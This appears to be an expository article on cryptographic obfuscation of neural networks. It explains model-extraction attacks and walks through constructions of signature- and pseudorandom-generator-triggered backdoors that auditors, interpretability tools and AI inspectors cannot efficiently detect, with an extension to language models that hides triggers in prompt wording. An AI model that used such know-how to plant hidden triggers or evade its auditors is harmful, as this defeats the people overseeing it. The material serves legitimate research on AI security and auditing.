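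### Swapping one model for another

Suppose model B has the weights 0, 1 and 0. It flips x₁ in the second layer instead of the first, so it gives the same answers as model A on all four inputs. If the construction is an indistinguishability obfuscator, the customer must be unable to tell which of the two models the developer encrypted. Garg and colleagues prove this with a hybrid argument that turns an obfuscation of A into an obfuscation of B in four steps:

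| Stage | Encrypted under key 1 | Encrypted under key 2 | Key inside the program | What hides the change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A | Key 1 | (honest obfuscation of A) |
| 1 | A | B | Key 1 | FHE |
| 2 | A | B | Key 2 | iO |
| 3 | B | B | Key 2 | FHE |
| 4 | B | B | Key 1 | iO (honest obfuscation of B) |

Each FHE step changes a ciphertext whose secret key appears nowhere in the published material, so anyone who could detect the change could break the encryption scheme.

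The iO steps replace one program with a program that contains the other key. This is allowed only if the two programs give the same output on every possible input. If the record is wrong, both output 0. If it is right, one program decrypts an encryption of A(x) and the other decrypts an encryption of B(x). A(x) and B(x) are equal because the models compute the same function.

The proof needs two keys because the program always contains one of them. A single key would have to both protect the model and sit inside the program, and iO does not guarantee that a key inside a program stays hidden. With a second key, the proof can change what is encrypted under that key while the program uses the first.

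The proof has four steps, compared with 2²⁰⁰⁰ in the construction of FHE from iO, so it doesn't require assuming sub-exponential security. It doesn't require circular security either, because the developer knows the depth of U in advance and can use leveled homomorphic encryption.

The two programs must agree on *every* input, though, and this imposes two requirements. First, decryption must never fail. In the toy example, the noise under key 1 can't exceed (1 + 5 + 4) × (1 + 2) = 30, far below the limit of about 500. Second, no record with a wrong result can pass the checks. Cryptographers know how to make much shorter proofs of correct computation, but many of these only make false proofs hard to find. If a false proof exists at all, the two programs can disagree on it, and the definition of iO no longer applies. The customer therefore has to submit the whole record, and the obfuscated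 program has to read it, which makes the program larger than the model it protects.

### Why not obfuscate the model directly?

Garg and colleagues had an obfuscator that could handle only shallow circuits, whose depth grows no faster than the logarithm of their size. This class is called NC¹, and a deep network doesn't obviously fit into it, because each layer needs the output of the one before.

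Checking a record takes only a shallow circuit. The program already has all the intermediate values, so it can check every gate at the same time and then combine the results in pairs. Combining a million results takes only 20 layers of AND gates. Many lattice-based FHE schemes also have shallow decryption circuits. The customer can therefore run the deep part of the computation on ciphertexts without obfuscation, leaving only the checking and decryption to the obfuscated program.

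The restriction to shallow circuits comes from a theorem by David Barrington, which turns a circuit into a sequence of matrices. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation of Circuits and its Application in Security* (Li and Di, 2022) illustrates it with the XOR of two bits. For each bit, the evaluator picks the identity matrix if the bit is 0 and a matrix that swaps two coordinates if it is 1. Multiplying the two matrices gives the identity if the bits are equal, since two swaps cancel, and a swap if they differ. Barrington showed that 5 × 5 matrices are enough for any circuit, but a circuit of depth d may need up to 4^d of them multiplied together. That is about a trillion matrices for depth 20, and a number with more than 600 digits for depth 1,000.

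Garg and colleagues hide the matrices by inserting a random matrix and its inverse between neighbouring steps. These random matrices cancel only if the evaluator multiplies everything in the right order. They also add random factors that stop the evaluator from using a bit as 0 in one step and as 1 in another. They then encode all the entries with a *multilinear map*, which lets the evaluator multiply the hidden numbers and test whether the final result is zero.

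Brakerski, Döttling and colleagues recount in *Candidate iO From Homomorphic Encryption Schemes* that cryptanalysts later found attacks on several obfuscators built from multilinear maps, including the one from 2013. The two-key construction is still valid because it works with any secure obfuscator for shallow circuits.

### Publishing a hint instead of a program

Brakerski and colleagues combine homomorphic encryption and obfuscation in another way, which they call *split FHE*. The developer publishes a short hint instead of a program that contains the secret key. The hint decrypts one particular ciphertext and is useless for any other.

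The hint comes from an encryption scheme by Ivan Damgård and Mads Jurik, in which each ciphertext contains a random number r that masks the message. The key holder can recover r and publish it as the hint, which lets anyone remove the mask. The hint is at most as long as the scheme's modulus N, but the message can be many times longer. If N has 2,048 bits, a 2,048-bit hint can decrypt a 204,800-bit message.

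This is useful for obfuscation because the message can be a table of the program's answers. For the toy classifier, the customer would homomorphically compute the answers to all four inputs, which are 0, 1, 0 and 0, and decrypt the result with the hint. The hint must be shorter than the table, because otherwise the developer could just publish the answers. For larger programs a complete table is far too long, but earlier work had shown how to build ordinary iO from a scheme whose output is only modestly shorter than the full table.

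Opening a result also reveals some of its noise, and someone who sees enough of this noise can solve for the FHE key with linear algebra. Brakerski and colleagues therefore hide the noise behind encrypted random numbers that anyone can generate with a hash function. They prove security only for an idealized version in which a trusted oracle supplies these numbers. For the real scheme, they have no proof from standard assumptions and rely on a conjecture that they describe as a natural strengthening of circular security. The security of the two-key construction is better supported, because its proof requires only secure FHE and secure iO for shallow circuits.

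### From a network to a circuit and back

So far the model has been a circuit, but customers expect a neural network. The developer can convert a trained network into a circuit, obfuscate the circuit and convert the result back into a network. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that this works with any iO for Boolean circuits. A developer who wanted to add a backdoor would do so just before obfuscating the circuit. If the developer uses the two-key construction, the encrypted models become constants in the circuit, and the released network carries out the homomorphic evaluations and the checks internally.

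The gates are easy to convert. For example, x AND y is the smaller of the two bits, which a network can compute as y − ReLU(y − x). Reading the binary digits of an input is harder. The first binary digit of a number between 0 and 1 jumps from 0 to 1 at exactly 0.5, but a ReLU network is continuous, so its output can only rise steeply there.

Suppose the network has one input, x, and needs its first three binary digits. To get the first digit, it computes 64·(x − 0.5), then changes any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. For x = 0.7 this gives 12.8, which becomes 1. The network subtracts the 0.5 that this digit stands for and continues in the same way to get the other two digits, 0 and 1. But for x = 0.505 the first result is 0.32, which is neither 0 nor 1, and the gates that receive it may produce nonsense.

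Kalavasis and colleagues solve this by evaluating the circuit on several slightly shifted copies of the input and taking the median of the answers. In this example the copies are 0.505, 0.53625 and 0.5675. The last two are far enough from the jump to be read correctly as 100, so they give the same answer, which is the median whatever the first copy gives. A network with n inputs needs 2n + 1 copies, because each input can cause at most one copy to be misread and a majority must be read correctly.

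The procedure makes the output less precise. Converting the network into a circuit that reads k binary digits of each input adds the rounding error from the first section, which is at most L/2^k, where L limits how strongly the output reacts to changes in the inputs. Obfuscation adds no error. The circuit's outputs for two inputs no more than 1/2^k apart differ by at most 3L/2^k, and converting the circuit back into a network adds at most twice that, or 6L/2^k. The total error is therefore at most 7L/2^k.

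With L = 10 and k = 20, the total is less than 0.00007. If a classifier approves loans when the score is above 0.5, its decision can change only for applicants whose original score was within 0.00007 of 0.5. Each additional digit halves the error. Even if L were a million, 37 digits would be enough for the same precision.

The bigger drawback is size. Each conversion increases the size only polynomially, but for n inputs the final network contains 2n + 1 copies of the obfuscated circuit. A loan application with five inputs needs 11 copies, and a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels needs 301,057. Language models don't need the shifted copies because tokens are already discrete, so their final network is larger than the obfuscated circuit by only a constant factor.

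### Obfuscating deep models without FHE

The two-key construction uses FHE to extend obfuscation from shallow circuits to circuits of any depth. Canetti and colleagues showed in 2015 that this step is possible without assuming FHE. They built on an idea that Benny Applebaum had used for black-box obfuscation, in which the obfuscated program produces a scrambled copy of the model that works for only one input.

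One way to make such a copy is Andrew Yao's *garbled circuit*. Each wire gets two random strings, called labels, one for 0 and one for 1. Each gate becomes a table with four rows in random order, one for each combination of input bits. Each row contains the correct output label, encrypted under the two matching input labels. Someone who has one label for each of a gate's input wires can decrypt only one row, which gives them an output label without revealing which bit it stands for. They repeat this gate by gate until they reach the output, then use a key from the developer to translate the final label into a bit.

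A garbled circuit is safe for only one input, because a customer who had both labels for an input wire could open additional rows and learn more about the model. The developer therefore obfuscates a program that contains the model and the key of a pseudorandom function. When the customer enters x, the program uses the function's value at x to generate fresh labels, garbles the whole model with them, and outputs the garbled circuit and the labels for x. The customer then evaluates the circuit with those labels.

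This program is shallow even if the model is deep, because it can prepare the tables for all gates at the same time. As in the two-key construction, the customer does the deep part of the computation outside the obfuscated program.

The security proof relies on the fact that anyone who knows the answer for x can produce a fake garbled circuit that looks real. If models A and B always give the same answers, their garbled copies for x both look like the same fake, and therefore like each other. The programs that produce these copies then have indistinguishable outputs on every input, which is the case that probabilistic iO covers.

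As with the NAND program, an attacker's advantage on each input must be well below 1/X, where X is the number of possible inputs. Here the developer can achieve this by making the labels longer, because nobody feeds them back into an obfuscated program. If k-bit labels limit the advantage to 2^(−√k), labels of 1.21 million bits limit it to 2⁻¹¹⁰⁰, well below the 1/X of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for 1,000-bit inputs.

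The method requires iO for shallow circuits and a puncturable pseudorandom function that a shallow circuit can compute, both sub-exponentially secure. A developer can therefore obfuscate a deep model without FHE, but this requires stronger security assumptions and labels that grow with the length of the input.

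## What would such a model hide, and what would still show?

How much an inspector can learn depends on who holds the key and who can read the answers. The table assumes an inspector who has the released program and can run it, but has no secret key. The FHE column covers a model that the developer has encrypted, with someone else holding the key. The iO column covers a model whose circuit the developer has obfuscated directly. The last column covers the two-key construction from the previous section.

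| | FHE, key held elsewhere | iO alone | Both (two-key construction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | Hidden | Unreadable in the code, but the answers may give them away | As with iO alone |
| **Architecture** | Hidden if the inspector runs a universal circuit, visible if the network itself takes its place | Hidden among designs of the same size and function | As with FHE |
| **Intermediate activations** | Ciphertexts | Readable bits of a scrambled circuit | Ciphertexts, plus scrambled bits inside the obfuscated program |
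| **User's input** | Hidden if the user encrypts it | Readable | Readable |
| **Output** | Ciphertext | Readable | Readable |
| **Program size** | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| **Running time** | Visible, but the same for every input | Visible, but the same for every input | Visible, but the same for every input |

"Hidden" is the strongest guarantee in the FHE column, because an inspector who learned even one bit of a weight would have broken the encryption scheme. The inspector can't read the model's answers either, unless the key holder decrypts them on request. The inspector can then infer things about the model from those answers, but the key holder can limit the number of requests. The buyer of an obfuscated model runs it on their own computer, so nobody can limit how many answers they get.

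### Size and running time

A circuit computes all of its gates on every input, so its running time reveals only its size. Anyone who knows the obfuscator can work out the original circuit's size from the size of the released program. To hide whether a model has 1 billion or 8 billion gates, a developer therefore has to pad the smaller one to 8 billion, and obfuscation then adds its own overhead.

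Language models reveal a little more, because they run the circuit once per token. This makes no difference with an obfuscated model, whose user can read the text anyway. But under FHE, the host can't see the token that marks the end of an answer. The user must either tell the host when to stop, which reveals the answer's length, or have it generate the maximum number of tokens every time.

### Tools that read activations

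Researchers study a network's activations, the numbers its units produce, to learn how it reaches its answers. In one common method, *activation patching*, they run the network on two inputs, copy an activation from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the answer depends on something the activation represents.

Under FHE, the activations are ciphertexts. In the toy loan classifier from the previous section, the sum x₁ + w₁ + w₂ is 130,139 for an applicant with no earlier default and 130,140 for one with a default. The inspector sees two different numbers but can't tell which of them encrypts a 1. Patching also fails in the two-key construction. If the inspector replaces 130,139 with 130,140 in the record, the obfuscated program detects the incorrect addition and outputs 0.

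With iO alone, every wire carries a readable bit, and the inspector can patch any of them. But the results describe the scrambled circuit and reveal little about the original. For example, no efficient tool can determine whether an obfuscated XOR circuit originally had a gate for "x and not y", because only one of the two designs in the first section has such a gate. A tool can still find facts about what the circuit computes, but not anything that differs between two designs of the same size and function.

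Simpler scrambling methods give much less protection. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) applied patching to GPT-2-small, an early language model, before and after lightweight scrambling without cryptography. The parts of the network that carry information from a repeated subject to the end of the prompt survived every transformation. The activation patterns became more diffuse, which makes an inspector's work harder but not impossible. The paper proposes adding homomorphic encryption to make such systems both private and auditable. An auditor could run a patching experiment on ciphertexts, but would need the key holder to decrypt the result.

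Even an unobfuscated network can be hard to analyse. In his talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson points out that deciding whether any input makes a given network output 1 is NP-hard. He asks what someone can efficiently learn from a network's weights beyond what they could learn by querying it, and expects that in the worst case cryptography could hide some information about the network's behaviour.

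### What the answers reveal

Queries alone can be enough to reconstruct a simple model. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and answers yes if the total is positive. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) describes an attack by Lowd and Meek that recovers such a classifier from its yes-or-no answers.

Suppose a bank's model approves a loan when 2·income − 3·debt − 40 is positive, with amounts in thousands of dollars. Someone with an obfuscated copy can recover the rule by following the steps in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024):

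1. *Find the boundary.* With no debt, the model rejects an income of 0 and approves an income of 100. By repeatedly halving this range, the buyer finds that the decision changes at 20. Twenty queries locate this point to within ten cents.
2. *Find the signs.* Starting from this point, slightly more income leads to approval and slightly more debt to rejection. The weight of income is therefore positive and that of debt negative.
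3. *Find the weights.* The buyer raises the debt to 10 and finds that the decision now changes at an income of 35. It takes 15 more in income to make up for 10 more in debt, so the weight of debt is −1.5 times the weight of income.
4. *Find the constant.* The total is zero at the boundary. If the weight of income is 1, the constant must be −20.

The recovered rule is income − 1.5·debt − 20, which is half the original. Every positive multiple of the rule gives the same decisions, so the buyer can't learn the factor of 2 from any number of queries, but can copy the model without it.

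A model that reveals more than its decision is even easier to copy. If the bank's model showed the score itself, the buyer could work out the exact weights from three queries, which would return −40 for an empty application, −38 for an income of 1 and −43 for a debt of 1. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao et al., 2025) reports that copying a linear model typically takes only one to four queries per parameter.

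Explanations also reveal a lot about a model. Some models come with a *counterfactual*, the smallest change to an application that would reverse the decision. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) studies how many counterfactuals an attacker needs to recover a linear model. The number depends on how the size of a change is measured. With straight-line distance, one is enough, because the shortest path to the decision boundary runs in the direction of the weights. An applicant with an income of 20 and a debt of 10 would need about 4.6 more in income and 6.9 less in debt, so the ratio of the debt weight to the income weight is −6.9 divided by 4.6, or −1.5.

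Larger networks take more work to copy. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that use explanations, attackers needed 1,000 queries to copy a handwritten-digit classifier with 95% accuracy when they saw only labels, but 10 when each answer included the gradient. The gradient measures how strongly the output reacts to each input. Obfuscation can deprive attackers of useful gradients. The converted network from the previous section reads its inputs as binary digits, so its output is flat almost everywhere and its gradients are useless for learning about the original.

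The method in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) recovers the parameters of deeper networks from labels, up to changes that preserve their behaviour. It assumes the attacker knows the number of layers and units, which obfuscation may conceal. A buyer who doesn't know them can still train an imitation on the model's answers.

### Why black-box obfuscation is impossible

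Black-box obfuscation would ensure that a buyer learns nothing from the code beyond what queries reveal. For the linear rule above, the developer can easily achieve this by recovering the rule from queries, as the buyer did, and publishing it. Anyone can read the published rule, but it reveals nothing that queries would not. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues observe in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, the full version of a 2001 paper) that this method works for any program that someone can learn exactly from queries. They also prove that no obfuscator can achieve black-box obfuscation for all programs.

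Their definition compares an attacker that has the obfuscated code with a simulator that is given only the program's size and the ability to query it. Both must run efficiently and output 1 or 0. The obfuscator is secure if, for every attacker, there is a simulator whose probability of outputting 1 differs only negligibly from the attacker's.

The proof uses a pair of programs that contain two random strings, α and β, each k bits long:

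- C outputs β if its input is α. On any other input, it outputs k zeros.
- D takes another program as its input and runs it on α for a limited number of steps. It outputs 1 if the result is β, and 0 otherwise.

An attacker with obfuscated copies of C and D can give C's code to D as input. D then outputs 1, because the obfuscated C still turns α into β. If the developer replaces C with a program Z that always outputs zeros, D outputs 0 unless β is all zeros. The attacker can therefore almost always tell whether the pair contains C or Z.

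A simulator has no code to give to D, so it can tell C from Z only by guessing α or producing its own program that turns α into β. If k is 128, a trillion queries have about a 3 in 10²⁷ chance of success. No simulator can match the attacker, however well the developer obfuscates the two programs.

Barak and colleagues extend the attack to a single program by merging C and D and adding an input bit that selects between them. The attacker extracts both parts and runs D on C as before. This works for programs that accept inputs of any length, but a circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so the obfuscated circuit may be too long to serve as its own input.

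For circuits, Barak and colleagues replace D with three functions. The first returns encryptions of the bits of α. The second takes two encrypted bits and a type of gate, and returns an encryption of the gate's output, much like the obfuscated NAND program in the second section. The third takes a list of ciphertexts and returns α if they decrypt to β. The attacker uses the second function to evaluate the code of C on the encrypted α, one gate at a time, and submits the result to the third. A simulator can use the same three functions, but it doesn't have C's gates to evaluate.

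The encryption in this version requires a one-way function. An efficient black-box obfuscator for all circuits could be used to build one, so the proof that no such obfuscator exists needs no further assumption.

The problem remains even if the obfuscator only has to handle shallow neural networks. Under common assumptions, such as that factoring is hard, Barak and colleagues find similar counterexamples among threshold circuits of constant depth. A threshold gate compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a fixed number, so these circuits are neural networks with a fixed number of layers.

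Barak and colleagues concede that their programs are somewhat contrived. It may well be possible to perfectly obfuscate a loan model trained on ordinary data, but no general-purpose obfuscator can guarantee it. Ideal black-box obfuscation would ensure that buyers of a model learn no more than they would from queries. iO doesn't guarantee this, although Kalavasis and colleagues write that companies could release obfuscated models with that assurance.

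### iO as the best possible obfuscation

In *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*, Goldwasser and Rothblum (2007) compare an obfuscated program with other programs rather than with a black box. They call an obfuscator *best-possible* if anything that can be learned efficiently from the obfuscation of a circuit C₁ can also be learned efficiently from any circuit C₂ of the same size and function. They prove that every efficient indistinguishability obfuscator is best-possible, and that every best-possible obfuscator is an indistinguishability obfuscator.

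The proof that iO is best-possible is short. Someone who has C₂ can obfuscate it themselves and run the tool on the result. The obfuscations of C₁ and C₂ are indistinguishable, so the tool's findings must be indistinguishable too.

The toy loan classifier's answers reveal that exactly one of w₁ and w₂ is 1, and any program that gives the right answers will reveal this too. iO hides which of the two is 1.

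Goldwasser and Rothblum stress that their definition gives no absolute guarantee that any particular information stays hidden. Their example is *ordered binary decision diagrams*, programs that read their input bits in a fixed order and branch at each one. Every function has a unique smallest diagram, which is easy to compute from any other reasonably small diagram for the same function. An obfuscator can publish this smallest diagram, so that any two diagrams for the same function become identical. In the smallest diagram for a password check, the only path that leads to 1 is the password, and anyone can read it. The obfuscator still meets the definition perfectly, because any other reasonably small diagram for the same check would reveal the password too.

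A general circuit can do better by storing f(p), where f is a one-way permutation and p is a random password, and accepting an input x if f(x) equals the stored value. The circuit accepts only p, and finding p requires inverting f.

iO also hides p when the developer obfuscates a plain circuit that contains p, padded to the same size as the circuit that uses f. If a tool could extract p from the obfuscated plain circuit, someone who knew only f(p) could build the circuit that uses f, obfuscate it and find p with the same tool.

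To show that iO hides a secret that affects the program's function, someone has to find a program of the same size that hides it. *OML* (2024), a proposal for models that work only with the owner's permission, describes a circuit that returns a model's real answer if the input comes with the owner's digital signature, and noise otherwise. *OML* argues that nobody could strip the signature check from an obfuscated copy, because the same method would also work on a version in which the check and the model are thoroughly entangled. This argument holds only if nobody can strip the check from the entangled version, which *OML* assumes without proof. Kalavasis and colleagues mention that obfuscation might also stop buyers from reusing parts of a network for other tasks. Whether iO would do this depends on whether some program of the same size prevents such reuse.

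### Does FHE hide anything more?

If the inspector can read the model's answers, FHE hides nothing that iO alone couldn't. Suppose a model has a million gates and its two-key version has a billion. The developer could instead pad the model to a billion gates and obfuscate it with iO. If a tool could extract some fact from the result, someone with the two-key version could obfuscate that and extract the same fact. The two-key version therefore can't hide anything that the padded and obfuscated model reveals. As with f in the password example, an encrypted version of that size only has to be possible, and the developer doesn't have to use it.

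This argument relies on the padding. Without it, the guarantee compares the obfuscated model only with other programs of a million gates, and these might all reveal something that a larger program could hide. Goldwasser and Rothblum note that their definition gets stronger as the programs being compared get larger.

The argument also assumes that the developer already has iO for deep circuits. FHE may still help build that obfuscator, though the developer can use garbled circuits instead.

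The argument no longer applies if FHE encrypts the answers, because a program that outputs ciphertexts computes a different function from one that outputs readable answers. With iO alone, a host that runs a diagnostic model for a hospital would have to enter the patient's scan and could read the result, whereas with FHE the host would see only ciphertexts.

If the model's developer doesn't trust the host either, the developer can give the host an obfuscated model to run on the encrypted scans. FHE then protects the patient's data from the host, while iO protects the model. The host can still run the obfuscated model on its own scans and learn whatever the results reveal.

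## Why could an auditor with all the weights not find a backdoor?

An auditor with every weight of an obfuscated model may be unable to find a backdoor in it, because any efficient test that found one would also break the obfuscator or a pseudorandom generator. Kalavasis and colleagues proved this in 2024, building on definitions by Goldwasser and colleagues and on a simpler backdoor from 2022 that no feasible number of queries can detect but that anyone who reads the code can see.

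### What undetectability means

An honest firm runs a procedure called Train, which returns a model h. A dishonest firm runs Backdoor, which returns a model h̃ and a secret key. The bank's auditor receives one of the two models and runs a test to tell which it is. Goldwasser and colleagues call the backdoor *black-box undetectable* if, for every data distribution, every efficient test that can only query the model is at most negligibly better than guessing at telling h from h̃. It is *white-box undetectable* if the same holds for tests that also receive the architecture and every weight. A weaker form of undetectability covers an auditor who sees only statistics, such as the model's average error on the bank's data.

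Both main definitions imply that the backdoored model is about as accurate as the honest one, since the auditor could otherwise detect the backdoor by measuring accuracy on a sample. Triggers must therefore be extremely rare among ordinary inputs.

A backdoor can be undetectable and still be easy to copy. Nobody can find the 128-bit password from the first section by querying the model, but an applicant who has bought one doctored application can read the password in it and reuse that password in friends' applications. *Non-replicability* rules this out. The definition compares a customer with an outsider. Both have the model, but the customer can also buy many triggers, choosing each request after seeing the earlier results. Each tries to produce two inputs that are close together but get opposite answers. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient customer, there is an efficient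 outsider who succeeds almost as often.

The customer may not submit a trigger they have bought. Otherwise, they could pair it with another nearby input and succeed without having learned anything. The definition also doesn't require both parties to fail, because many classifiers have such pairs, called *adversarial examples*, even without a backdoor.

### A backdoor that only a signature can open

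A digital signature scheme has a secret signing key, whose holder can sign any message, and a public verification key, which anyone can use to check a signature. No efficient attacker can sign a new message without the signing key, even after seeing signatures on many messages of their choice. One-way functions are enough to build such a scheme.

Goldwasser and colleagues use signatures to add a backdoor to any model h. They treat the input as three parts: a long part w, a single bit y, and a string σ as long as a signature. The backdoored model works as follows:

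- If σ is a valid signature of w and y, the model gives the answer that y stands for.
- Otherwise it gives the same answer as h.

Only the firm can produce triggers, because only it has the signing key. With n-bit signatures, turning an application into a trigger changes at most n + 1 of its bits.

An auditor who can only submit queries gets the same answers from both models unless a query contains a valid signature, which the auditor would have to forge. Their chance of forging one in any polynomial number of attempts is negligible, however they choose their queries.

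An auditor who can read the code still can't use the backdoor, because the code contains only the verification key, and finding an input on which h̃ and h differ requires forging a signature. But the auditor only needs to know that the backdoor exists, and a signature check in a loan model would look suspicious. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the check from someone who inspects the model. They also describe a version whose check looks more like part of a trained network, but they could not prove that an auditor would overlook it.

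The proof of non-replicability shows how an outsider can do whatever a customer can. The outsider generates a new pair of keys, puts the new verification key into the model, and runs the customer's method on this altered copy. The outsider holds the new signing key, so they can supply every trigger the method asks for. The method then produces a pair of inputs with opposite answers. Neither input can contain a new valid signature, except with negligible probability, because that would be a forgery. The pair must therefore be a natural adversarial example, which also works on the original model.

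*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) tests this kind of backdoor on image classifiers and reports that it is undetectable and non-replicable for anyone who can only query the model. The paper lists its strict reliance on black-box access as a limitation and leaves a white-box version to future work.

### Why obfuscating the signature check is not enough

The firm could try to hide the signature check by obfuscating the model, but Goldwasser and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the guarantees of iO are too weak to give white-box undetectability. An obfuscated model looks nothing like an ordinarily trained one, so an auditor who expects an ordinary network will notice immediately. Also, iO hides the difference only between programs that agree on every input, and h and h̃ disagree on many validly signed inputs.

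Kalavasis and colleagues avoid the first problem by changing what counts as an honest model. In their *honest obfuscated pipeline*, a firm trains a network by any method, converts it to a circuit, and obfuscates the circuit. An honest firm might do this to protect its trade secrets or training data. A dishonest firm follows the same steps but alters the circuit just before obfuscating it. They prove that if one-way functions and iO exist, every honest obfuscated pipeline admits a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

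They doubt that anyone could prove this for arbitrary training procedures. For example, if a procedure always returned the same network, an auditor could detect a backdoor by comparing the weights with that network's. The 2022 paper achieved white-box undetectability only for networks built on randomly drawn features, and that backdoor was replicable.

The remaining problem is that a working backdoor has to change the model's answers on some inputs. Kalavasis and colleagues solve it by adding a second condition to the signature check. This condition may be possible or impossible to satisfy, and no efficient test can determine which.

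### The proof

Let G be a pseudorandom generator that stretches a 128-bit seed into a 256-bit string, and let C be the circuit of the clean model. For any 256-bit string r, let C_r be a circuit that reads 128 bits of its input as a seed u and computes G(u). If G(u) = r and the input also contains a valid signature, C_r gives the answer the firm wants. Otherwise it gives the same answer as C.

Suppose first that r is a random 256-bit string. There are 2²⁵⁶ such strings, but G has at most 2¹²⁸ different outputs, one for each seed. The probability that r is one of the outputs is at most 2¹²⁸/2²⁵⁶ = 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 in 10³⁹, so almost certainly no seed satisfies the condition.

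The same thing happens with a tiny generator that stretches two bits into four. It has four seeds, whose outputs might be 0110, 1011, 0001 and 1100. If r is 0111, no seed produces it. The condition is still in the circuit but is never met, so the circuit always gives the same answers as C. A random r would be one of the outputs up to a quarter of the time with such a small generator, but practically never with 128-bit seeds.

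C and the dormant C_r agree on every input, so if the firm pads C to the size of C_r, iO guarantees that nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscations apart.

Now suppose the firm picks a secret random seed s and sets r = G(s). Someone who knows s can satisfy the condition by including s in the input, so the backdoor works if the input also has a valid signature. The circuit contains only G(s), which no efficient test can tell from a random string. The same is true after the circuit is obfuscated, because anyone who receives a string r can build C_r and obfuscate it. A test that could tell the two kinds of obfuscated circuit apart would therefore also tell the outputs of G from random strings.

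The complete proof is therefore a chain of three programs:

| Program that the firm obfuscates | Can any input open the backdoor? | What hides the change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| C, padded | There is no backdoor | (honest model) |
| C_r with a random r | No, except with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸ | iO |
| C_r with r = G(s) | Yes, with s and a valid signature | The pseudorandom generator |

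Suppose no efficient test has an advantage above 2⁻¹⁰⁰ against either the obfuscator or the generator. By the hybrid argument, the auditor's advantage in telling the first program from the last is then at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰ + 2⁻¹²⁸ + 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or just over 2⁻⁹⁹. An auditor who is equally likely to receive an honest or a backdoored model can guess which one it is with probability at most about 1/2 + 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The chain has only two steps, so the proof doesn't need the sub-exponential security that constructing FHE from iO required.

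Kalavasis and colleagues also explain why the condition has to use a pseudorandom generator. Undetectability requires every efficient test to fail on a randomly produced model, and a generator with a random seed achieves this. Building in a logical formula that has a solution in the backdoored model and none in the honest one would not guarantee it, even though deciding whether a formula has a solution is NP-hard. NP-hardness only means that no efficient algorithm can decide this for *every* formula. If the firm always used the same formula, a test with the solution written into it would detect the backdoor.

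The printed proof needs two small repairs that don't affect the result. Its appendix writes the condition as G(u) = G(r), but r is twice as long as a seed, and the argument only works with G(u) = r. The proof also doesn't mention the padding. If honest firms didn't pad their circuits, an auditor who knew the clean circuit's size could notice the extra gates. The theorem therefore applies to pipelines in which honest firms add enough padding to fit the condition.

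The signature check makes the backdoor non-replicable, but it isn't needed to hide the backdoor. Without the check, every trigger would contain the same seed s, and a customer could copy s from one application to another. Kalavasis and colleagues write that non-replicability depends on obfuscation, because anyone who inspected the plain network would see the secret signing key. But the circuit they define contains only the verification key. The 2022 backdoor has the same design and is non-replicable even when its code is readable.

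*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes iO as a heavy tool for turning black-box guarantees into white-box ones. This proof also needs the generator, because iO alone can hide only a backdoor that no input triggers.

Kalavasis and colleagues extend the result to language models by assuming a *steganographic function* that can hide the seed in the wording of a prompt. The extension does not provide non-replicability.

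### What the auditor cannot do

The theorem shows that an auditor can't efficiently tell an obfuscated model with this backdoor from an honest obfuscated model. This rules out even unreliable detectors. Suppose a company sold a tool that flagged 30% of backdoored obfuscated models and only 5% of honest ones. We could then run it on models with a dormant condition, in which r is random:

- If it flags 5% of them, it can tell random strings from the outputs of the generator.
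- If it flags 30% of them, it can tell apart the obfuscations of two circuits that compute the same function.
- If it flags some percentage in between, it can do both to some extent, and at least one of the two gaps is 12.5 percentage points or more.

In each case the tool would break one of the assumptions. By the same reasoning, a detector that never flags an honest obfuscated model will also miss practically all of the backdoored ones.

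How the tool works makes no difference, as long as it is efficient. Accuracy tests fail, as they did with the password in the first section, because the test samples will almost certainly not include a trigger.

Statistics computed from the weights would not help the auditor either. The auditor might compute the average weight, the norm of each layer or the spectrum of a matrix. If any such number tended to be higher in backdoored models, comparing it with a threshold would be an efficient test for the backdoor, and the theorem rules out all such tests, including those based on statistics that nobody has thought of yet.

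Interpretability methods such as activation patching are efficient computations too, so after obfuscation they can't reliably detect even that the model compares something with a fixed 256-bit string. The dormant circuit also makes this comparison, but the clean circuit doesn't. A tool that reliably found the comparison after obfuscation could therefore tell these two circuits apart, which iO rules out. The same limit applies to an AI system that examines the weights, if it runs in polynomial time.

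The theorem also affects attempts to certify that a model is *robust*, meaning that small changes to an input never reverse its answer. An honest obfuscated model may be robust, but the backdoored version has a trigger close to every input. A certifier that approved the honest model and never approved a model with such triggers could therefore be used to detect the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that undetectable backdoors are an obstacle to any such certificate, including those for training methods not yet invented.

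Michael Kim, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, similarly said in IEEE Spectrum's *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm* that its backdoors evade existing detection strategies and "even ones that could be developed in the future". For the signature backdoor, this is true only of strategies that rely on queries.

Even having the original network wouldn't help the auditor. The proof doesn't require the clean circuit C to be secret, so a bank could have C, the training data and the obfuscated model, and still be unable to tell whether the firm had obfuscated C faithfully. Finding a trigger, an input on which C and the obfuscated model disagree, would prove that it hadn't, so the auditor has only a negligible chance of finding one.

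However, the theorem doesn't prevent the auditor from noticing that the firm has obfuscated the model, and it doesn't protect every backdoor in an obfuscated model. If the trigger were a six-digit password, an auditor could find it by trying a million inputs. An auditor with unlimited time could also expose the backdoor of Kalavasis and colleagues by comparing the model with C on every possible input.

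### Backdoors planted through training data

The dishonest firm in the proof edits the circuit directly, but many real attackers can only *poison* the training data by adding examples with labels of their choice. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that these attackers can't get the same kind of protection.

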